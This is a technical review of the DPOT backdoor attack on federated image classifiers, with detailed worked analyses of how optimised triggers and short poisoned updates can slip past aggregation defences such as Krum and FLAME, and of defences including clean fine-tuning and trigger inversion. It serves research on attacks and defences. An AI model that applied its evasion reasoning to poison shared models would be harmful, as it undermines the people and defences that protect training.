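Ranking pixels by gradient ignores how far each one can move. If the pixel with the largest gradient is already at its limit in every image, choosing it gains nothing. Images with plain black or white backgrounds contain many pixels at their limit. The usual problem with gradients, that a straight-line approximation breaks down over a long step, doesn't arise here because the model is linear and the gradient is exact.

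A tight L-infinity limit makes the ranking more reliable. If no pixel may change by more than 0.05, all three pixels can change by the full amount, and the gains are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, in the same order as the gradients. The first pixel remains the best choice until the limit reaches 0.15, where the first and second both gain 0.3. SIBA's limit of about 0.03 is well below that. A tight limit doesn't remove the problem completely, because a pixel with an average of 0.99 can still rise by only 0.01.

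Replaced triggers have a further difficulty in deep networks, where the gradient at a pixel differs from image to image. Summing gradients suits a trigger that adds the same amount to every image, but DPOT's trigger replaces the original values. Suppose a pixel is 0 in one image, where the loss gradient is −1, and 1 in another, where the gradient is +1. Making the pixel mid-grey in both images would lower the loss by about 0.5 in each, but the gradients sum to zero, so top-k selection ranks the pixel last. This could happen wherever images of the target class tend to be mid-grey and other images are either very dark or very bright.

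The first-order argument for top-k selection assumes equal limits on every change, so it doesn't apply to a trigger whose values may go anywhere between black and white. This doesn't show that DPOT usually selects bad pixels, and with a budget of dozens of pixels, a few poor choices may not matter much.

### Why a low loss makes the update look ordinary

Zhang and colleagues argue that optimising the trigger also helps to hide the malicious update. Their theoretical argument uses linear regression, where the model outputs a weighted sum w·x and the target is a number y* instead of a label.

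Let x′ be an image with the trigger, and let r = w·x′ − y* be the error. The squared loss is r², and its gradient with respect to the weights is 2rx′. The length of this gradient is

2|r| × ‖x′‖₂ = 2 × √loss × ‖x′‖₂.

An image with d elements between 0 and 1 has an L2 norm of at most √d, so the gradient's L2 norm is at most 2√(d × loss). Reducing the loss by a factor of 100 therefore lowers this limit by a factor of 10.

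Now suppose that a share p of the client's images carry the trigger. The gradient on all its data is

(1 − p) × (clean gradient) + p × (backdoor gradient).

If the backdoor gradient is close to zero, the combined gradient points in almost the same direction as the clean gradient but is shorter. With half the images poisoned, it is half as long. A defence that compares directions would detect little difference, and one that shrinks long updates would leave this one unchanged.

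The three-pixel model shows how much depends on the trigger. Take one image with pixels 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, for which the output is 2.6, and let the attacker's target be 4.2:

| Pixel changed | Output | Loss | Length of backdoor gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.56 | 3.36 |
| First, to 1 | 2.9 | 1.69 | 2.95 |
| Second, to 1 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Third, to 0 | 3.1 | 1.21 | 2.03 |

Changing the second pixel reaches the target exactly and leaves no backdoor gradient. The gradient ranking instead selects the first pixel, which leaves 88% of the gradient that the same image would produce with a wrong label and no trigger. A poor mask makes the attack less effective and easier to detect.

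Zhang and colleagues also claim that an optimal trigger has a loss no higher than that of a fixed trigger. This is true almost by definition, because an attacker who may choose any trigger of k elements could choose the fixed one. But DPOT doesn't search all such triggers, so it can end with a higher loss than a fixed trigger. In the table, turning the second pixel white in every round gives a loss of 0, while DPOT's two stages end at 1.69.

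Designing a new trigger each round wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. The gradient for the first row with a trigger is (−2.6, −0.52, −1.3), so training on that poisoned image raises the first weight five times as fast as the second. Unless the honest clients' updates offset this, the first pixel will rank even further ahead in the next round. In a deep network, the same feedback could help the attacker. If training on a trigger makes the model more sensitive to its pixels, the next ranking will tend to select many of them again, and the poison from successive rounds can still accumulate.

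### Teaching and hiding shrink together

When the trigger already produces the target output, the backdoor gradient is zero and the poisoned images don't change the model. This conceals the poisoning, but it also means the poisoning adds nothing to the backdoor.

The calculation can be taken one step further. After a single gradient step of size η, the poisoned images have added

−2ηp × r × x′

to the client's update. The length of this addition, which is what a defence might notice, is 2ηp|r| × ‖x′‖₂. It moves the output on the triggered image towards the target by 2ηp|r| × ‖x′‖₂². Dividing the second quantity by the first leaves ‖x′‖₂, and the error r cancels out. A better trigger reduces the amount that the poison still has to teach, but for images of the same length, each unit of visible change teaches no more than before.

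With ηp = 0.05, training on the first-pixel trigger adds 0.15 to the length of the update and raises the output from 2.9 to about 3.07. After the server averages this client's update with those of nine others, the poison raises the output by less than 0.02. Training on the second-pixel trigger adds nothing to the update, yet that trigger works perfectly.

The paper's abstract comes close to saying this when it describes the optimised trigger as leaving backdoor data with "minimal effect on model updates". If that effect were zero, the trigger would be a universal adversarial perturbation under an L0 limit, which the attacker renews whenever the model changes. Such a trigger would survive every rule for combining updates because it wouldn't need malicious updates.

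Other triggers, like DOPA's, have had a large part of their effect before any poisoning. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was as high as 60% before the attacker began to poison the local model. *BackFed* also found that attacks with optimised triggers had higher ASRs and lasted longer than attacks with static ones. Some of that advantage may come from the triggers' effect before poisoning rather than from better poisoning.

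DPOT makes most sense as a backdoor attack in intermediate cases, such as a head start of 60%, where the model still has something to learn. The trigger itself produces part of the effect, the remaining error is moderate, and the poisoned images need to change the model only a little. The linear argument supports this reading, but not the stronger idea that an update can teach the model a great deal while looking as if it taught nothing.

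### After the first gradient step

The linear calculation describes one gradient, computed at the global model. But DPOT's clients train a deep network for five passes through their data, taking many gradient steps that each change the weights.

Part of the argument also holds for a deep classifier. With the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the target label, the gradient with respect to that label's score has size 1 − q. A triggered image with a loss of 0.05 has q = 0.95, so this size is 0.05, compared with 0.9 at a loss of 2.3. The earlier layers then multiply this gradient by factors that depend on the image. If those factors aren't huge, a loss close to zero still means a very small first gradient. But when two triggers have moderate losses, the one with the lower loss could produce the larger gradient. This can happen even in linear regression,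 where an error of 1 on an image of length 1.5 gives a gradient of length 3, but an error of 1.2 on an image of length 1 gives only 2.4.

Several steps change the picture more. Take a model with two weights, u₁ and u₂, both starting at 0. The loss on the client's clean images is (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)², so clean training moves both weights towards 1. The loss on the poisoned images is u₂², which is already zero. A malicious client poisons half its data, an honest client poisons none, and both take gradient steps of size 0.1:

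| Steps | Honest update | Malicious update | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.20) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0° |
| 5 | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.41, 0.34) | 6° |
| 50 | (1.00, 1.00) | (0.99, 0.50) | 18° |

After one step, the two updates point in exactly the same direction, as the argument implies. But training on the clean images has moved u₂ away from 0, so the poisoned images no longer have zero loss and start to pull it back towards 0. By the fiftieth step, the malicious client's second weight has stopped halfway.

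"The poison teaches nothing" is strictly true only of the first step. Over a longer run, poisoned images that add no new response can still protect an existing one from the client's own clean training. That protection also turns the update away from the honest direction, which makes the attack more visible. With one malicious client among ten equal ones, the protection has little effect. The average of u₂ after 50 steps is 0.95, compared with 1 if every client is honest.

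Whether a server would notice an angle of 6° or 18° depends on how much honest updates differ from each other. If clients have very different data, their updates may diverge by far more than that, and a malicious one could pass unnoticed even with a sizeable backdoor gradient. A small deviation could stand out when their data are alike. We can't determine from the propositions whether a server would notice, because that also depends on the network and the aggregation rule. Nor can we tell from the final ASR alone, because a high figure may come from the trigger without the poisoned updates. Zhang and colleagues therefore usefully measure the trigger's success both on its own and with poisoned updates.

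## DPOT tested against nine aggregation rules

Zhang and colleagues tested DPOT against plain averaging and eight other aggregation rules, because whether a server would notice the attack's model updates depends on how it combines them. They conclude that DPOT undermines the defences and outperforms earlier attacks. However, the CIFAR-10 results from a control in which no client poisoned any data suggest that two of the rules blocked most of the poisoning, and that DPOT succeeded under those rules mainly because its triggers already fooled an honestly trained model.

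### What each rule treats as suspicious

Averaging, the usual weighted mean of the updates, treats nothing as suspicious and so serves as the undefended baseline.

Under the median rule, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, so it doesn't matter how extreme the outer values are.

Trimmed mean also sorts the values for each parameter, then discards a fixed number from the top and bottom and averages the rest. Like the median, it limits the influence of extreme values but does not evaluate an update as a whole.

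Krum scores each whole update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the maximum number assumed to be malicious. It accepts only the update with the lowest total, so an update far from its neighbours is unlikely to be chosen.

RFA approximates the geometric median of the updates by repeated weighted averaging. A distant update gets a low weight but still counts for something.

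FLAIR finds the parameters that a client's update moves in the opposite direction from the global model's last change, and adds up the squares of the client's changes to them. Clients with the highest and lowest totals lose reputation. Reputation builds up over the rounds and determines how much weight each client gets.

FLCert divides the clients into groups, trains a separate global model for each group, and classifies each test input by a vote among the models. It does not look for suspicious updates, but a malicious client can corrupt only the models of the groups it belongs to.

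FLAME groups the updates by direction and discards those outside the main cluster. It then shrinks any remaining update longer than the median length and adds random noise to the combined model.

FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose accumulated updates point in very similar directions, because attackers with a shared goal tend to push the model the same way. This comparison doesn't help against a lone attacker, since no other client shares its goal.

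An example shows the strength and the weakness of rules that look for outliers. Four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 for one parameter, and a malicious client sends a fifth value. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values. Krum allows for one malicious client, so it compares each value with its two nearest neighbours.

| Rule | Result if the malicious client sends −3 | Result if it sends 0.95 |
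|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The three robust rules cancel the effect of −3, but the median and Krum both select 0.95. In a network with millions of parameters, Krum would use that client's entire update, including any changes that make the model respond to a trigger.

### Why a short update can look normal

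In the linear argument for DPOT, when a client puts a perfect trigger on half of its images, its first gradient step has the usual direction but half the usual length.

Krum may actually prefer this update. Suppose the honest updates have an average of length M, and each differs from that average by a random vector of length s. Random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2s². The squared distance from the half-length update to an honest one is about

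M²/4 + s²/4 + s² = M²/4 + 1.25s².

This is less than 2s² whenever M² is less than 3s². For example, with M = 1 and s = 1, it is 1.5, compared with 2 between honest updates. As the clients' data differ more, s grows and a shortened update looks more central.

FLAIR could react differently because halving every change divides its square by four. This may put the malicious client among the lowest totals, which FLAIR also penalises. FLAME should let the update through.

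These predictions cover only the first gradient step with a perfect trigger, so only an experiment can show how the rules affect DPOT in a real network.

### The experimental setting

Zhang and colleagues tested DPOT on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from many writers. They simulated 50 or 100 clients and made about 5% of them malicious (two of the 50, or 4%). Each malicious client poisoned half of its data, so if all clients held equal amounts, 2% to 2.5% of all training images carried a trigger.

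The researchers measured the ASR in each round using the trigger that DPOT had designed for that round. They report the final-round ASR and the average over the rounds. The average combines results from different triggers, so it does not describe the success of any one trigger. The final ASR is more relevant to someone who plans to attack the finished model.

This scoring method suits an attacker who can replace the trigger at any time. Someone who has stuck a printed trigger on a road sign can't do that. To assess such an attack, researchers would have to save one trigger and keep testing it as the global model changes.

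### Larger triggers

On CIFAR-10, DPOT's success under the two strictest tests depended heavily on the trigger budget:

| Trigger budget | ASR under FLAIR | ASR under FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| 9 elements | 27% | 21% |
| 25 elements | 62% | 60% |
| 49 elements | 89% | 100% |
| 100 elements | 99% | 100% |

A fixed trigger never exceeded 33% under either rule. DPOT with a nine-element trigger also stayed at or below 33%, so optimisation alone did not make a very small trigger effective.

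Trigger size seems to matter more when the server blocks most of the poisoning. It had made little difference to A3FL under norm clipping, but that defence rejects no updates, so the model had plenty of opportunity to learn even a small trigger.

The ASRs in the table may rise with trigger size for two reasons. A larger trigger may be easier for the model to learn, so that fewer or weaker malicious updates suffice. It may also work better on a model that nobody has poisoned. Every trigger that fits a limit of 25 elements also fits a limit of 100, so the best 100-element trigger must fool a clean model at least as often as the best 25-element one. The ASRs combine both effects, and separating them would require a control without poisoning at each size.

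### DPOT against A3FL

On CIFAR-10, DPOT reached an attack success rate of 100% under averaging, compared with 48.9% for A3FL. Under FLAME, the rates were 59.8% and 13.7%. A3FL optimises the colours of a fixed square, while DPOT also chooses which pixels to change, and this choice seems to bring a large benefit.

Zhang and colleagues ran A3FL without model poisoning, although A3FL's threat model allows it. Restricting both attacks to poisoned data makes the comparison of triggers fairer, but it does not show how DPOT compares with A3FL when A3FL also uses model poisoning.

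The restriction probably doesn't explain A3FL's low result under averaging, though. A3FL came close to 100% in its own main experiments, which did not use model poisoning either. Qin and colleagues also found that it came close to 100% under averaging, with only one malicious client in 100.

The stage of training may have mattered, since A3FL with few malicious clients was weaker early in training. The two studies may also have configured the malicious clients differently. A result of 48.9% is unusually low for A3FL without a defence, so DPOT's 51-point lead is not a reliable measure of how much choosing the trigger's location helps in general.

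The result under FLAME agrees better with other work. Qin and colleagues found an ASR of 17.86% for A3FL with 5% of clients malicious, close to the 13.7% here, which makes DPOT's 46-point advantage under FLAME look more credible. But the control shows that an advantage in ASR can arise without poisoning.

### The same attack without any poisoned data

In the control, the attacker designs a trigger for the current global model, but no client trains on it, so any success must come from the trigger's effect on an honestly trained model. The table compares this control with the full attack. The last column gives the share of the control's failures that poisoning turned into successes, assuming that poisoning did not undo any of the control's successes.

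| Dataset and rule | Measure | ASR without poisoning | ASR with poisoning | Share of failures converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, averaging | Average ASR | 50.9% | 98.5% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, FLAIR | Average ASR | 45.9% | 50.7% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, FLAME | Average ASR | 51.0% | about 56% | about 10% |
| FEMNIST, FLAME | Final ASR | 34.7% | 99.2% | 99% |

Under averaging, poisoning nearly doubled the ASR on CIFAR-10. The optimised trigger already worked on many images without poisoning, and the malicious updates made it work on most of the others. This confirms that a deep network can learn much of its response to the trigger from DPOT's poisoned images, as in an ordinary backdoor.

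Poisoning added 47.6 points under averaging but only about five under either FLAIR or FLAME. If the malicious updates had been indistinguishable from honest ones, FLAIR would have treated them the same way, and the gain should have been closer to 47.6 points. FLAME's result is harder to interpret because its noise and clipping can weaken an update that passes the clustering step. A record of which updates FLAME accepted would show which part of the defence reduced the gain.

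These figures count against the idea that DPOT conceals its updates, at least on CIFAR-10 with these two rules. FLAME mostly succeeded in protecting the training process, although a server operator who saw only the ASR of 56% might conclude that it had half failed. The remaining problem was that about half of the triggered images fooled the model even without malicious training.

The averages may slightly understate the effect of poisoning. In the test of trigger sizes, a 25-element trigger reached an ASR of 62% under FLAIR, well above the 50.7% average, so the ASR probably rose during the attack. Some of that rise could come from poison that accumulated late, or from the clean model becoming easier to fool as training progressed. The fairest comparison is therefore between final ASRs with and without poisoning.

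In the control, which had no poisoning, DPOT's triggers averaged 45.9% under FLAIR and 51.0% under FLAME, while the fixed triggers stayed at or below 33% even with poisoning. Most of DPOT's lead over the fixed triggers therefore came from finding an input change that worked without poisoning. The same is probably true of its lead over A3FL under FLAME, although the control's 51.0% is an average over rounds and cannot simply be subtracted from DPOT's 59.8%.

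DPOT's freedom to choose positions may partly explain this test-time effect, since influential pixels are good places for an adversarial change. That freedom is not essential, though, because DOPA's trigger fooled an honestly trained model on about half the images while confined to a fixed square in the corner.

FLCert's voting is another reason to separate the two effects. With two malicious clients and five separate groups, at least three group models receive no malicious updates. A trigger could still win the vote if it exploited a weakness that all the models share, because keeping out malicious updates would not remove that weakness.

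### FEMNIST, where the poison got through

The FEMNIST result is the strongest evidence that DPOT's poisoned data can survive a robust aggregation rule. Under FLAME, the final ASR rose from 34.7% to 99.2%, far more than the test-time effect can explain.

However, fixed triggers also did well against FLAME on FEMNIST, so FLAME evidently failed to stop ordinary data poisoning on this dataset. DPOT's success there is good evidence that its backdoor survived, but not that the trigger needed to be optimised.

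One likely reason is that images of handwritten characters usually have a mostly blank background. This would make a fixed trigger easy to learn, as it did for BadNets on MNIST.

Differences between writers may also help to hide malicious clients, because FLAME has less basis for rejecting a malicious update when honest updates point in many directions. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) provides some support for this explanation on MNIST. With one of its training algorithms, a BadNets-style trigger had an average ASR across defences of 50.1% when clients had similar data and 89.8% when their data differed.

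DBA's ASR instead fell from 45.1% to 18.4% in that benchmark, so uneven data do not help every attack. The FEMNIST experiment also cannot show whether blank backgrounds or different writers mattered more. Placing the same fixed trigger on images with varied backgrounds, while keeping each client's mixture of characters the same, would help separate the two effects.

### Clean accuracy under Krum

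Krum reduced clean accuracy in these experiments. It keeps only one client's update, so each new global model reflects that client's local training alone. When clients have different data, that update may improve the model on some classes and worsen it on others.

This makes Krum a poor test of whether an attack is useful in practice. Even when Krum stops the attack, the operator is left with a damaged model, so they might not want to use Krum at all. Whether Krum stops DPOT also depends on chance, because a single accepted malicious update replaces the honest clients' whole contribution for that round.

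A rule that keeps more updates would avoid some of this damage but would not necessarily be more secure. Averaging keeps all of them, and DPOT reached 100% against it.

### What happens after poisoning stops

The May 2024 version of DPOT has no test after poisoning stops, so its results do not measure persistence as Lian and colleagues define it.

There are at least two ways to measure whether DPOT's backdoor persists after the poisoning stops. A researcher could save the last trigger from the attack and test it on each later global model, which would suit an attacker who has left the system and can no longer see the model. The researcher could also design a new trigger for each later model, which would suit an attacker who still receives the model but no longer submits poisoned updates.

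The second measurement could stay high indefinitely even if honest training erased the whole backdoor. On CIFAR-10, fresh triggers averaged about 50% ASR without poisoning. If the ASR fell from 98% to 50% after the attack and then stopped falling, this would suggest that the backdoor had disappeared and only the test-time effect remained. A researcher who did not run the control might report that half of the backdoor survived.

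The model might forget its poisoned response to a saved trigger, and changes in its weights might also weaken the trigger's adversarial effect. Testing it on a second model, trained for the same number of rounds without the attack, would show how much of the trigger's remaining success depended on poisoning.

### Newer ways to combine updates

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that does not require the number of malicious clients to be known. The server estimates the probability that each client is honest and uses these probabilities as weights to average the clients' updates. It then recalculates the probabilities from each update's distance to that average, and repeats both steps until the average and the probabilities stabilize.

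This is useful when the number of attackers changes from round to round, because Krum and trimmed mean need that number in advance. The tests include clients that alternate between honest and malicious behaviour. But the rule relies on distance, so a malicious update close to the average will receive a high probability of being honest. By the earlier calculation, DPOT's shortened first update could receive an especially high probability when honest clients differ a lot.

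Another problem is that the printed algorithm, followed literally, always returns the plain average. It starts by setting every probability to 1. The update formula contains the number of clients minus the sum of the probabilities, which is then zero, so every new probability is also 1. The software used for the experiments presumably starts from different values.

Karakulev and colleagues ran a backdoor test with 20 clients in which malicious clients add a small pixel pattern to images of class 0 and relabel them as class 8. This tests resistance to an ordinary poisoned trigger. An attacker who redesigns the trigger for every global model poses a different problem, because the aggregation rule cannot remove attack success that does not depend on an update.

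### Adding a repair after aggregation

A malicious update that looks normal may change the model only slightly. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a defence around this possibility in *Hammer and Anvil*. They describe each attack by δ, the L2 distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one.

They argue that rules such as Krum and FLAME work best when δ is large, because the malicious updates then stand out. When δ is small, the updates get through aggregation, but a little further training on clean data should remove the weak backdoor they leave behind. An attack can escape both defences only if there is a gap between the ranges of δ they cover and its δ falls in that gap.

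The repair method, clipped super-fine-tuning, trains the combined model on a small clean dataset with a varying learning rate. It limits gradient size because the high learning rate at the start could otherwise destroy the model. In the main experiments, the server needs 2,000 clean images (4% of the training data), fewer than one client holds.

Fenaux and colleagues tested the combination against a much stronger attacker than DPOT's. This attacker sees all the honest updates before submitting its own, knows exactly how the server will combine them, and can send any update. Against Krum, for example, it searches along the line between its preferred update and the honest average for the most harmful point that Krum will still accept.

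The experiments used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and 20 clients. An ASR of 50% or more counted as breaking the defence. The attacker controlled up to eight clients:

| Aggregation rule | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Malicious clients needed with the repair added | ASR with the repair | Clean accuracy with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
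| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.51% | 79.56% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.73% | 79.11% |

Multi-Metrics keeps the updates that look most normal by several measures of distance and direction. Median of means averages updates within random groups, then takes the median of those averages. Adding the repair helped four of the five rules, but median of means still failed with the same two malicious clients. The repair alone failed against one malicious client.

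The three combinations that withstood the attack had clean accuracies between 74.86% and 79.56%. Attacked models without a defence had accuracies of about 83% to 85%, so the protection reduced accuracy. The combinations also withstood the attack on MNIST and when clients had different mixtures of classes. This supports the idea that a weak backdoor is easier to remove, though an attack the researchers did not try might still succeed.

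The result for FLAME alone fits DPOT's control quite well. Even this well-informed attacker could not break FLAME with one malicious client in 20, or 5%, which is about the same share as in DPOT's experiments. It needed a second client. DPOT's attacker controls only its data, so it is not surprising that poisoning added just five points under FLAME on CIFAR-10.

### What a repair could remove from DPOT

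Fenaux and colleagues also tested DBA, BadNets, model replacement and Neurotoxin, an attack designed to last longer by avoiding parameters that honest clients change a lot. With eight malicious clients, all four stayed below 22% against the three successful combinations, and most were below 4%. DPOT was not among these attacks, so applying the results to it requires some inference.

If DPOT's updates pass because they change the model very little, clean fine-tuning should remove much of what the model learns from them. But DPOT shows why δ is an imperfect measure of a backdoor's strength. The half-length update from the linear argument differs from the honest average by M/2, even though the model learned nothing from the poisoned images. That difference comes entirely from the clean training that the client left out.

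The test-time effect is a more serious problem for this kind of repair. Fine-tuning tries to make the model resemble one trained only on clean data, but in DPOT's control experiment, triggers designed for such models had an average ASR of about 50% on CIFAR-10. Even if the server removed every trace of poisoning, a new trigger could therefore come close to the ASR at which the defence counts as broken.

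A trigger designed before the repair might work less well afterward, because fine-tuning changes the model it was designed for. If so, the drop in ASR would overstate how much of the backdoor the repair had removed. The appropriate baseline would be an honestly trained model given the same fine-tuning and tested with a trigger designed before that fine-tuning.

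## Recovering and bounding small triggers: the defender's side

A defender can try to reconstruct the trigger, whereas clean fine-tuning tries to repair the model without looking for it. This approach, called trigger inversion, searches for the smallest pattern that reaches a fixed success rate. DPOT's attacker solves nearly the same problem, but fixes the number of elements and looks for the pattern that best produces the target label.

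Inversion can reveal a backdoor but can't prove that a model has none. To get a proof, the defender has to change how the model trains and makes predictions.

### One search per label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for a backdoor's target label by comparing the smallest patterns that send every image to each label. If a nine-pixel trigger sends every image to "airplane", the smallest pattern with that effect has at most nine pixels. For a label without a backdoor, the pattern usually has to be much larger, because it must outweigh whatever the image shows. An unusually small pattern therefore suggests that its label is the backdoor's target.

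The defender knows neither the target label nor the trigger. For each possible label y, the search looks for a mask m and trigger values v that minimise

L(x(1 − m) + vm, y) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images x. This is the replaced form of a trigger, with one mask entry per pixel and one trigger value per channel. The mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust them. An entry of 0.3 mixes 30% of the trigger's colour with 70% of the original pixel.

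The L1 norm, here the sum of the mask entries, replaces the L0 norm, which has no useful gradient. The two are equal if every entry is 0 or 1, but they can differ a lot for fractional masks. A mask with a hundred entries of 0.1 and the rest 0 has an L1 norm of 10 but an L0 norm of 100.

The search adjusts λ as it runs, so that the pattern shrinks but still flips the label of more than 99% of the clean images. The defender repeats the search for every label. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds and all of them took 5.2 hours. Stopping the searches early, then completing only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones for comparison, reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

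### How small is suspicious?

Neural Cleanse compares each pattern's norm with the median norm. Suppose a model has seven labels, and the patterns have these norms:

12, 48, 55, 60, 62, 70, 81.

The median is 60. The distances from it are 48, 12, 5, 0, 2, 10 and 21, and their median is 10. This second median is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that one extreme value barely affects. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. The smallest pattern's anomaly index is then

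48/(1.4826 × 10) = 3.24.

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median, so it would flag this one.

Now suppose the norms are 12, 36, 50, 60, 64, 80 and 102. The smallest norm and the median haven't changed, but the MAD is 20 and the index falls to 1.62. The same trigger now goes undetected because the other labels' norms vary more.

### What Neural Cleanse recovered

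Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had white squares in the bottom right corner, which the researchers had planted by poisoning 10% to 20% of the data. The other two came from the earlier Trojaning attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The L1 norms of the masks were:

| Model | Original trigger | Recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
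| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojaning attack, square | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojaning attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 |

Every recovered pattern had an ASR above 97.5%. In the first four models, the pattern appeared in the same place as the trigger, though often with pixels that were not white. In the last two, it appeared somewhere else. Inversion therefore estimates how small a change can activate the backdoor, which may be much smaller than the trigger the attacker used. Lian and colleagues similarly found that a single bar of a split trigger had most of the effect of all four bars together.

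The method also flagged 23 labels in the YouTube model that were not backdoor targets. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that this is still useful because those labels are easier to reach than the others. But a defender who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model would have 24 labels to investigate. The tested attacks are also fairly easy cases, because they use compact, bright patches and high poisoning rates.

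### Replacing the mask with two numbers

Neural Cleanse searches for the mask and the trigger values together, and a poor value of one can keep the other from improving. At one pixel, the pattern changes the image by m(v − x), where m is the mask value, v is the trigger value and x is the original pixel value. Suppose the backdoor responds to white, x is 0.5, and v starts at 0.3. Increasing m would darken the pixel, so gradient descent lowers m instead. As m approaches zero, v has less effect on the image and almost stops changing. The search may then leave out a pixel that belongs to the trigger.

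Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, do without a mask. They give each channel value two adjustable numbers, one for brightening it and one for darkening it. Each number b passes through the function

½(tanh(b) + 1),

which is 0.002 at b = −3, 0.5 at b = 0 and 0.998 at b = 3. The new pixel value is the original plus the brightening minus the darkening, clipped to the valid range. A penalty on the total change, which counts only the largest of each pixel's three channels, keeps the pattern small.

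The function is nearly flat at both ends, so most changes end up close to zero or close to the maximum. A single tanh covering the range from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at zero, where most pixel changes should stay. Unlike the elimination method that Li, Xue and colleagues used to design triggers, this search can restore a pixel it has almost dropped.

Tao and colleagues compared the methods on a clean ImageNet model. Each pattern had to turn images of one class into another. Averaged over their eight pairs of classes, the results were:

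| Method | Pixels changed | ASR on new images | Minutes per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel elimination | 1,605 | 1.0% | 968 |
| Neural Cleanse | 26,473 | 42.3% | 9.2 |
| Tao and colleagues | 578 | 62.3% | 4.3 |

Neural Cleanse changed over half of the 50,176 pixels, most of them probably only slightly. The new patterns are about 46 times smaller, not quite the "two orders of magnitude" reported in the paper. On CIFAR-10, the new method's average ASR was 78.22%, compared with 65.52% for Neural Cleanse. Trimming the Neural Cleanse patterns to the same number of pixels as the new ones lowered their ASR to 39.83%.

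This comparison measures how well each method finds small patterns, not how well it detects backdoors. A better search also finds smaller patterns for labels the backdoor doesn't target, so it helps detection only if the target label's pattern shrinks more than the others do.

For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, Neural Cleanse produced anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74 on four datasets. The new search produced indices between 2.25 and 3.15, high enough to flag every model. But on 300 models from the TrojAI backdoor-detection competition, adding the new search to an existing scanner raised its accuracy by only 2%, from nearly 90%.

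### Why inversion misses some sparse triggers

A trigger of four pixels has the same L1 norm whether they are in the corners or in a block. But scattering them can make the trigger harder to find if the backdoor responds only when all the pieces are present. Adding one piece then has no effect, so the gradient doesn't show where the others are.

*DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on a backdoor of this kind in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The search found dense patterns that could produce almost any label, so the real target did not stand out. Limiting the pattern to a small area did not reveal the target either. DBA's split triggers are less protected because one piece often works alone, and a repair based on Neural Cleanse weakened them even in the corner layout.

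Neural Cleanse did not flag SIBA's backdoors, which use faint triggers, but its L1 penalty does not rule out such patterns. Brightening a mid-grey pixel by 0.03 takes a mask entry of only 0.06, so a mask covering a hundred such pixels has an L1 norm of about 6, less than that of a solid nine-pixel patch. The failure may therefore be due more to the search than to the choice of norm.

Natural patterns can also hide a backdoor. Tao and colleagues found 39 pixels that made a clean CIFAR-10 model classify 83% of airplanes as dogs. A nine-pixel trigger would still stand out as unusually small, but a 100-pixel one might not. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch and relies on an unstated assumption that clean models need large ones. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a recovered pattern that worked almost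 perfectly for an unpoisoned class. A defender who finds such a pattern has found a real weakness but might wrongly conclude that someone planted it.

A backdoor may also respond only in a narrow region around the exact trigger, which makes the trigger harder to find, as the GRASP study analysed in 2024. Suppose one pixel's trigger value is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the backdoor's response falls steadily to zero at a distance w on either side. If w is 0.6, gradient descent has a slope to follow from any starting value above 0.2. If w is 0.05, it has one only between 0.75 and 0.85. If the trigger has nine such pixels and all must start in range, a random start works 13% of the time when w is 0.6 and once in a billion tries when w is 0.05.

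Ordinary patches seem to work across a wide region of pixel values. Li, Zhai and colleagues found that brightening the grey pixels of a patch did not weaken it, and Neural Cleanse recovered working patterns with the wrong colours. An attacker might evade inversion by making this region narrow, but a printed trigger has to work under different lighting and at different distances, so this is more plausible for digital inputs than for stickers.

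### Does an L1 limit suit sparse triggers better?

Dunnett and colleagues benchmarked sixteen methods of removing backdoors against eight attacks, in 122,236 experiments. The defender had the model's weights and between 2 and 100 clean images per class, but no triggered images. Several methods first approximate the trigger, limiting either its L1 or its L2 norm.

The survey reports that L1 limits did not clearly improve mitigation of sparse triggers, although L1 should suit them better than L2, because an L2 penalty favours many small changes over a few large ones.

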